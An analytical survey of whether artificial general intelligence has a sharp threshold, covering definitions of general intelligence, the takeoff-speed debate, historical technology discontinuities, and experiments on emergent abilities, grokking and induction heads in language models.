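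But the definition assumes unlimited time and memory, so we can infer little from it about what a machine can do when either is limited. Suppose a computer makes 10¹² guesses a second. In a day it can find any 56-bit password. A computer ten times as fast can find any 59-bit password. The two are equally universal, and the faster one is only slightly more competent at this task. Turing made the same qualification when he wrote that Babbage's nineteenth-century design could mimic any digital machine "if its storage capacity and speed were adequate". The Manchester computer that he programmed was already universal, apart from its finite memory. Yet he thought that a program able to pass as human in conversation might take sixty programmers fifty years to write by hand, and need about 10⁹ bits of storage to run.

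Deutsch's boundary depends on universality of explanation, for which computational universality is only an analogy. He makes a separate argument about how anyone could specify an AGI, and *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his example. A programmer can list the correct outputs of a temperature-conversion program in advance, but no one can do the same for acceptable new explanations of dark matter, because writing the list would require creating the explanations.

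That is true of lists, but developers can also specify a task by a test. A mathematician can ask for a valid proof of a conjecture without already having one, and then check the result. Genewein and colleagues cite results from 2026 that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts an AI generated in a single batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Deutsch could reply that a proof is not an explanation and that people still chose what to reward. This would protect his claim but make it harder to say what a machine must do to show that it has crossed the line.

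Others deny that humans are universal. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun. If a surgeon cut the optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a random but fixed order, the brain would receive the same information but would never learn to see as well as before. Yampolskiy also quotes Chollet, who says that people cannot cope with spaces of four or more dimensions and concludes that general intelligence is a spectrum. These examples show that people learn some things far more easily than others. They do not refute Deutsch, because his claim is about what people can understand in principle, and mathematicians do understand four-dimensional geometry. But a mind that would need a million years to understand something also counts as universal in principle, so his line is little help in judging which machines could do a person's work.

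Yampolskiy draws a sharp line. He counts a system as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, a standard no human meets. This makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence, so he infers that the debate over how fast AI would go from one to the other resolves to "hard takeoff, from definitions". But his definition only changes which systems count as AGI. It doesn't affect how quickly developers could get from human-level systems to superintelligent ones.

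### Goertzel's core hypothesis

Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis says that creating broad systems is qualitatively different from creating narrow ones, but it doesn't name any quantity that has a critical value. It implies a threshold only if the design methods that produce narrow systems will not produce a general one, however much engineers improve them. Goertzel defended a premise of this kind in 2023 for language models such as GPT-4. He called them "closed-scope" because, in his view, their very wide range is still a subset of the tasks that appear on the internet when developers train them, whereas people keep inventing things that nobody could do a century earlier. He concluded that, with realistic amounts of computing power, incremental improvement of language models was not a viable route to human-level AGI.

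Goertzel was judging the systems of mid-2023, and later results count against part of his verdict. Besides the mathematics, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. A model could not have copied these solutions from the internet. Goertzel could answer that proving theorems and writing code are familiar kinds of task, even when the particular problem is new. But then a closed scope includes much of science and engineering, and the contrast with people depends on their ability to invent new kinds of task. His broader conclusion is still open, since Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

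In 2015 Goertzel wrote that no one had shown how to achieve complex language processing with purely "subsymbolic" methods, which include neural networks. In a 2023 paper he acknowledged that language models had since done so. This shows how hard the core hypothesis is to test, though it doesn't refute it. Whenever a simple method acquires an ability that seemed to need a different design, a supporter can say that the qualitative difference is in some other ability.

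In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) gives a newer argument that no single advance in design can produce AGI. The preprint lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is that a system's symbols must connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Bakshi infers the conclusion from the claim that the constraints are not reducible to one another, meaning that no law translates the terms of one science into those of another. The inference is weak, because one cause can have effects that several sciences describe. For example, learning to read improves a person's grasp of both contracts and prices, although no law translates legal terms into economic ones.

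### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's measure, which they published in 2007, has no place for a threshold. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including its rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. In words, the score adds up how well the agent does everywhere, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights matter because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Yampolskiy also discusses. If every possible problem counted equally, all methods would do equally well on average,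 since whatever helps on some problems hurts on others.

The scores agents can achieve on this scale have no gaps. Mastering one more environment raises an agent's score by at most that environment's weight, which is tiny for complex environments. An engineer can also combine an agent that scores 0.2 with one that scores 0.6 by building a third that tosses a biased coin at the start and then behaves like one or the other. Changing the bias produces any score in between. No score has a special status in the formula below the maximum, which belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, which no computer can run.

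Because of this continuum, Genewein and colleagues (June 2026, since revised) set no exact threshold for AGI. For their purposes, it is enough that AGI and superintelligence are far apart on the scale. They place superintelligence above tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A system at expert level in everything would be somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, and they see no need for a separate name for it.

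Genewein and colleagues also say that, given ideal algorithms, the score rises smoothly with compute. The coin-tossing agent helps to explain why. If a weak agent needs little compute and a strong one needs a lot, a designer whose average compute budget is halfway between them can run each half the time and get half the improvement. Real developers do not have ideal algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues accept that both the profiles of actual systems and progress may be jagged.

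A continuous scale does not rule out a phase change. Density is measured on a continuous scale, yet water's density drops abruptly when it boils. The Legg-Hutter measure supports only the narrower claim that no score is a natural threshold for calling a system "AGI".

It does not show where human level is on the scale either, because no general method can calculate K. Yampolskiy suggested in 2020 that an agent combining the AI abilities of the time would already outscore any individual person. In 2023, Goertzel thought it unclear how a language model would compare with one person, but he was sure it would score far below humanity as a whole. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. In a language with a built-in chess command, chess would count for much more.

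### Majumdar's theorems

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) is mainly about the choice of tasks. Von Neumann had argued in his Illinois lectures that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without saying what surroundings it works in. People, for example, survive well on the earth's surface but not on the ocean floor. Majumdar formalizes this point by requiring anyone who calls a system an AGI to specify a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The system must also satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom, for example, requires it to reach a set standard on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

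Majumdar proves that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the probability on a single task that the system does well, and then on a single task that it does badly. If every task is a game of chess, a chess program passes the breadth axiom, although Majumdar includes that axiom to exclude competence in a single domain. Because the proof uses the most extreme distributions possible, it doesn't show how much the classification would vary between reasonably broad ones.

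Another theorem concerns small shifts in the probability distribution over tasks. Majumdar moves a share η of the total probability onto a task that the system fails. The system then fails at least that often, so it no longer satisfies the breadth axiom if η is larger than δ, the allowed failure rate. The paper claims that "arbitrarily small" shifts can remove the property, but the proof does not support this, because it covers only shifts larger than δ. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 1%. A shift of η can raise the failure rate by at most η, so no shift smaller than four percentage points can take away the system's breadth. Arbitrarily small shifts matter only for a system exactly at the limit, as with any threshold.

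A third result is that no program, including the AI itself, can always decide correctly whether a system is an AGI. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But the theorem depends on programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. A tester could in principle run such an agent on every task in a finite list, or on a random sample from an infinite one. A sample of ten thousand tasks would give the failure rate to within two percentage points with a probability above 99.9%. This would certify breadth in most cases, though not for a system very close to the limit.

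Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they name the tasks and the method of scoring. This is too harsh on forecasters who do name them, and the theorems do not show that the boundary is fuzzy. Once someone fixes the tasks, probabilities, standards and budget, every system either satisfies the axioms or fails them, so the line is sharp. There are many such lines, one for each choice, much as a supervaluationist would expect. An improving system might cross most of them within a month, or it might cross the first one decades before the last. This depends on how its abilities grow, and the theorems contain no assumption about that.

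## Comparisons with human evolution and past technologies

No theorem settles how quickly abilities grow in practice, so people on every side of the debate look to history. Human evolution is the only known case of general intelligence arising from something less general. There are many more cases from past technologies, with measurements, but few involve intelligence.

### From chimpanzees to people

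The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Yet humans have landed on the moon, far beyond chimpanzees' use of stones to crack nuts. If tripling the size of much the same brain made such a large difference, there may be a threshold of general ability between the two species, and developers might cross a similar one as they keep enlarging neural networks.

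Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has done most to develop this argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he treats the evolution of our ancestors as evidence of what extra investment in a brain yields. Selection kept favouring larger brains, so he infers that the returns did not fall off sharply. In a 2021 exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he argued that our ancestors were selected for making hand axes and outwitting one another, not for physics, yet people with much the same brains built nuclear reactors. Evolution had no time to add a separate adaptation for each new field, so he concludes that a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have improved it in a great many fields at once, and that some change to an AI design could do the same.

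This argument infers abilities from brains and effects on the world from abilities, but the dates suggest that abilities and effects are only loosely connected. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago with a brain of roughly modern size, but everyone lived by foraging until farming began about 12,000 years ago.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, attributes the human advantage mainly to culture. People copy one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate across generations. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. On this view, a general AI would owe its power to a large stock of knowledge and tools, which no single laboratory could assemble quickly.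 But Hanson also thinks growth has accelerated sharply in the past. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging and about every 900 years under farming, a roughly 250-fold acceleration.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano objects in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not optimizing for technology. Richard Ngo's post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the passage at length. Chimpanzees do not face strong selection for making tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from sharing what they know even when the group gains a lot. Once selection began to favor these skills, they could improve very quickly.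 AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements early and their systems to become more useful at a steadier pace.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts reasons that if Christiano is right, a designer aiming for human-like success could build something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a person but somewhat less capable. On this account, no such animal exists because evolution didn't select for it. AI Impacts also doubts that extra computing power would suddenly produce outsized gains near human level, because developers would already be using a great deal of it if it were such a cheap way to improve a system.

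Yudkowsky answers that Christiano explains why evolution took an uneven path, but that small changes with very broad effects are still possible, and developers could stumble on one as evolution did. Ngo adds that researchers also overlook things, such as neural networks, which the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a training objective and let an automatic process work out the details. They might train a system on tasks that are easy to score and get general ability as a by-product, as happened to some extent with the language model GPT-3.

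Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims and makes a very rough guess at the probability of each. He puts 50% on the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. The argument needs both claims, and if they were independent, the probability that both are true would be 15%.

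### A difference of degree or of kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He also saw the sorites problem. He thought it would be impossible to say where the word "man" should first apply in a gradual series of forms from an ape-like creature to modern humans, and that this mattered very little.

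Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli reject the first of these claims in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They argue that many animals notice similarities between things they perceive, but that only people reason about abstract relations and the roles that things play in them. In experiments they cite, pigeons and baboons learned to distinguish a screen of sixteen identical icons from one of sixteen different icons, but their accuracy fell when the screens held fewer icons. An animal that had grasped the relation "same" should do as well with two icons as with sixteen, so Penn and his colleagues infer that these animals were responding to the amount of variety on the screen.

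The journal printed more than twenty commentaries with the article. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton cited birds as counterexamples, including scrub-jays, which hide their food again if another bird watched them hide it the first time. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie agreed that people are far better at relational thinking but attributed much of the difference to language. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could match pairs of objects by their relation, which chimpanzees without the tokens generally failed to do. If learning symbols can close part of the gap, some of what looks like a difference in kind comes from learning.

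The anatomy fits Darwin's view better, because the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly what one would expect in a primate brain of that size (*The human brain in numbers*, 2009). Estimates for a chimpanzee are near 28 billion. In rodents, brain size grows much faster than neuron count, so a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms.

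That does not refute a threshold, because the argument from chimpanzees requires a threshold in scale. But total neuron count would be a poor control parameter. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

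### How copying could create a threshold

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantities and causes, both groups scored about 68%. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored about 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children, but the pattern is what we would expect if Hanson's account is right.

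Ngo draws on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland to describe how a modest advantage in copying could become an enormous one. If one person teaches a skill to another, who teaches a third, and so on, and each copy succeeds with probability p, the skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − p) people, including its inventor. The same sum applies to Turing's chains of ideas. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 people to 20.

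If each person who has the skill teaches m others, and each pupil learns it with probability p, the skill can spread without limit once m × p exceeds 1. This product is the counterpart of Turing's k. With two pupils each, the critical value of p is one half. A species could therefore pass quite abruptly from losing most of its inventions to keeping them, even if its copying improved slowly or its groups grew slowly.

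Experiments with apes are consistent with this, though none has measured the critical value. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) built a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage. Young children had two and a half hours, and in five of the eight groups at least two children reached it. The children taught and imitated one another much more than the chimpanzees did. But chimpanzees can learn from others what they fail to invent. When Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) left a different puzzle with 66 chimpanzees for three months, none solved it, but 14 learned the solution after the researchers trained a demonstrator in each group.

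If culture explains the human jump in ability, a similar jump may not occur in AI. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues against the expectation that AI abilities will outpace the training process as human abilities outpaced natural selection. Animals learn a great deal in a lifetime, but their genes pass on very little of it, so most of it is lost when they die. Culture removed that bottleneck for humans. AI developers never had it, because they train each model on humanity's recorded knowledge and can copy a finished model exactly. Models without long-term memory may have a partial counterpart, since they lose what they learn during use. A method that let thousands of copies keep and share their experience would remove a bottleneck similar to the one Pope describes.

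Human evolution shows that an ape-like brain can become a generally intelligent one within a few million years, without a designer. It doesn't show whether the change was gradual or sudden, because the intermediate species are extinct. *Homo erectus*, with a brain about two-thirds the size of ours, made much the same kind of hand axe for over a million years, which could mean that general intelligence requires a larger brain or that the species had too little culture. There is also a selection effect, because only a generally intelligent species can ask how its intelligence evolved. Its members will find that general intelligence evolved in their own past, whether that outcome is common or extremely rare.

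### Jumps in past technologies

Technology at least provides more than one case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected inventions that looked abrupt, chose measures with usable historical data, and fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the progress before each new record. It measured each jump by how many years early the record came. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, the 200-unit gain would normally have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

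The researchers called a jump large if it exceeded a hundred years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out. In 38 trends they found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced those 14 jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor that worked at unexpectedly high temperatures. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image-recognition errors, had a jump of even ten years, although the image data covered only two earlier years.

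Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust jump. That figure is a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. However, patchy records meant the researchers could follow some trends only for short periods. They may have missed jumps outside those periods, which would make the figure too low.

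The result also depends on what one measures and on which curve one extends, as these pairs from the investigation show.

| Technology | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given cost | No clear progress |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Time to send 140 characters | 2,085 years |
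| First transatlantic telegraph | Time to send more than about 1,400 words | None, as a ship was faster |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size, against an exponential trend | About 400 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size, against an accelerating (hyperbolic) trend | 11 or 13 years |

In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter objects to choosing a measure and a time window so that the suddenness of nuclear weapons disappears. The objection is a strong one, because someone who chooses the measure after seeing the data can find or avoid a jump almost at will. The measure should depend on the question. Energy per weight matters to an air force that must destroy a city with one aeroplane, while cost matters to someone buying explosives for a quarry.

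Grace found that jumps were more common in measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Features are often not the main purpose of a product, so a builder with unusual aims can push one far beyond the trend. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. This gives Christiano some support, since what people care about most seems to improve more smoothly. In AI, a score on one specialised test is more like a feature, while the value of all the work that AI does is more like a main purpose.

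### What carries over to AI

The transatlantic flight of 1919 suggests one way steady progress could produce a jump in AI. It was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed for sixteen years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Someone who followed the separate trends could have predicted the jump, as Grace notes of the similar case of missiles. In AI, reliability could matter in the way range did for aeroplanes. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes less than 1% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. If a system already worked much faster than people, it could start to matter quite suddenly once it made few enough mistakes.

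Nuclear weapons combined several possible causes of a jump: a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction that needs a critical mass, and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. Grace also counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply and lastingly. In 14 of them, such a change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

The simplest base rate is an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. At that rate, someone who watched a hundred unrelated measures for a decade would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Counting by years may also mislead in a fast-moving field. As a share of progress, large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the total improvement in a trend.

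Even the 1% figure is weak evidence about whether AGI will seem to arrive suddenly, because a hundred years of earlier progress is a very high bar when progress is already fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* therefore distinguishes discontinuous change from change that is continuous but fast. If a laboratory made the whole transition overnight on the shallow curve in the earlier worked example, it would be only 4.4 years ahead of the trend, which is too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate jump.

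## Experiments on sudden learning in neural networks

Researchers can train the same kind of neural network at many sizes and test each one. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, but researchers disagree about whether particular abilities appear as smoothly.

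### Abilities that appear at a certain scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that many abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores. On their graphs, performance stays near chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then climbs well above chance. The paper lists these thresholds for several abilities.

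| Ability | Model | Training compute (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Benefiting from written reasoning in maths word problems | LaMDA | 1 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
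| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Wei and colleagues called such a change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. In physics, the definition does not require the change to be surprising, and water, for example, boils at a predictable temperature.

The data were also sparse. PaLM's score on the word-meaning test jumped between two models whose training compute differed nearly tenfold, so a steep but continuous rise would have looked the same. The thresholds were not fixed either. Wei and colleagues noted that better data could lower them, and that another team had soon taught smaller models to follow instructions. The models date from 2020 to 2022, so the table is not a guide to the scale an ability requires today.

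### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the models improve gradually and that the scoring makes the improvement look abrupt. Suppose an answer has L tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a completely correct answer earns a point. If the errors are independent, the model's accuracy is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

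| Accuracy per token | Answers completely right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column looks like a sudden breakthrough, while the last column falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent, but the formula produces curves with the same shape as the published ones.

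The formula also gives the width of such a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token, ℓ, falls as a power of the number of parameters. Since p = e^(−ℓ), accuracy is e^(−Lℓ). It reaches 10% when Lℓ is about 2.3 and 90% when Lℓ is about 0.105, so the loss has to fall about 22-fold in between, whether the answer has ten tokens or a thousand. With a longer answer, the climb starts at a larger model, but the number of parameters must still grow by the same multiple to complete it. A true phase change, by contrast, gets narrower as the number of interacting parts grows.

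To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by distance from the correct answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model with a 0.5 probability of getting each token right gets only about one ten-token answer in a thousand right and would most likely score zero on a hundred questions.

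Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For the LaMDA models, the jumps under the multiple-choice rule disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They could also create jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

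Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can make small, compounding gains look like emergence, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved while accuracy was still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right, and because it did not predict the scale at which an ability would emerge.

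*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no score but rises continuously under a finer one. The finer score is more informative about how capability depends on compute, but the yes-or-no score may be the right one for judging effects on the world, since a bank has no use for a balance with one wrong digit. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument mainly makes the jumps less surprising, because a developer who tracks accuracy per token can estimate when whole answers will start to be correct.

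*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims of emergence. A claim is stronger if it holds when the scoring rule or prompt changes and when easy and hard questions are examined separately, and if someone can identify the underlying mechanism.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

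Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, did 28 shorter runs with smaller models, and tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

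On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese set of exams, and a set of school maths problems in both languages), every model stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues rescored the two exam tests by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The threshold remained, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but the researchers argue that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task.

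Once the loss fell below the threshold, scores climbed gradually. The curve therefore bends rather than jumps, much like the magnetisation of cooling iron. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. Four tests shared this threshold, but that is less striking than it seems because two of them use the same maths problems in different languages and the other two are both exams.

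A hard limit in a network's design could also cause a jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. But the number of layers is always a whole number, so it cannot vary smoothly. The limit is also less strict for a model that writes out its reasoning, because the text passes through all the layers again for each new token.

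Chance can also cause jumps in performance. Every training run starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks of each size with several different seeds. They found that performance could rise smoothly with size or jump suddenly, depending on the seeds. This happened because most runs either learned the skill or failed to, with few in between.

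Suppose that a run that learns a skill scores 95% and a run that fails to learn it scores 5%. If 10% of runs succeed at a small size and 90% succeed at a large one, the average over many runs rises from 14% to 86%, and the rise can be smooth. Someone who trains only one model at each size will probably see a leap from 5% to 95%. Developers of large models usually train only one at each size because each run is so expensive.

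Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with continuous measures of loss, so harsh scoring doesn't explain it. They also found that the split into two groups could appear abruptly at a certain size, well before most runs succeeded. A skill can thus become possible at a fairly sharp point, and the share of networks that acquire it can then rise gradually.

### Grokking

Some sudden improvements happen while a single network is training. Alethea Power and colleagues described the best-known example in 2022 and named it grokking. They trained each small transformer on part of a table of clock arithmetic and tested it on the rest. In clock arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, so on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37.

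In their most dramatic example, the network answered nearly all its training questions correctly within about a thousand steps. It had memorised them, and it did no better than chance on questions it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on those unseen questions hardly changed for about 100,000 steps, then began to climb, and was almost perfect by about a million steps. The climb took several times as long as everything before it, but it looks almost vertical on the usual graph, where each unit of distance along the horizontal axis means ten times as many steps.

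Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained one to add numbers on the 113-hour clock and found that it represented each number as an angle. It added two numbers by combining their angles, using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

A full turn leads back to the start, so the sum wraps round as it does on a clock. Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how far it had developed at any point in training. In one test, they removed everything except the angle calculations and checked how well the network still performed. They also tried removing the angle calculations to see how much worse it did on its training questions.

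These measures divided the training into three stages. First, the network memorised the answers to its training questions. Then the angle method formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on new questions barely changed. Finally, the memorised answers faded because of weight decay, a training rule that penalises large parameters and so favours a compact general method over a long list of answers. Accuracy on new questions rose sharply only in this last stage, when most of the method had already formed. Someone with the right internal measure could have predicted the jump, although Nanda and colleagues found that measure by studying a network that had already learned the method.

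This kind of hidden progress doesn't require memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks trained on a single pass through their data. At first they do badly on both training and test questions. They gradually build internal features that don't visibly affect performance, then suddenly master the whole task. Du and colleagues suggest that something like grokking may also occur within a language model's training, since the model could master one pattern, such as addition, while still learning most of its other data.

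### Induction heads

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported a sudden change in language models. The change involves attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a text mentions "Petra Novak" and later mentions "Petra" again, the two heads can help the model predict "Novak" as the next word.

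1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Novak" now carries the information that "Petra" came before it.
2. At the second "Petra", a head in a later layer picks out the token with that record, which is "Novak".
3. The later head, called an induction head, raises the probability that "Novak" comes next.

The method works for any pair of tokens, including names that never appeared in the training data, so it gives a model a general way to learn from the text in front of it. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed within a short period early in training, in models of many sizes with at least two layers. In the same period, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. This measure is continuous, so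 all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the change. In small models, removing the heads also removed much of the ability. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

### Looking for a true phase transition

A steep curve is not necessarily a phase transition. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, applies the term to prompting. After two examples in which the minus sign meant "plus", every leading model he tested changed its answer to "8 − 3" from 5 to 11. In Chang's theory, a model follows whichever rule has the higher score, so its answer would switch suddenly even if the scores changed smoothly.

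In November 2025, Hong and Hong made a more systematic attempt in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five seeds. At intervals, they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. They tracked the average length of the correct words and how many different correct and incorrect words the model produced. They also counted words in windows of 21 and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 if the words are scattered at random and lower if they are more evenly spread.

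Several of these measures changed together around steps 230 to 250, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and correct words became more evenly spread. The word "you" replaced the fragments "y" and "yo". Hong and Hong interpret the temporary rise in errors as a sign that the system was crossing a barrier between two stable states, as in a first-order transition.

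Hong and Hong say that their continuous statistics answer Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, but this is only partly true, because those statistics depend on a yes-or-no label for each word. "You", for example, counts as correct only if all three letters are right. The timing is also less exact than it seems, since they describe their snapshot at step 300 as approaching the transition and the one at step 350 as within it. They acknowledge that they studied a single architecture and a single text. They leave the most important test, whether the transition becomes sharper in larger systems, to future work.

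*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examines a much larger model, Pythia-1.4B, at 19 points from the beginning to the end of its training, with the training step as the control parameter. One internal measure, the inertia coefficient, jumps to near zero when the model enters what the paper calls its working phase. Another, the contraction rate, is about zero before that point and then rises without a jump. The paper interprets the change as a phase transition, but whether it looks abrupt depends on which measure one plots. The 19 points are also far apart late in training, so a steep climb between two of them could look like a jump.

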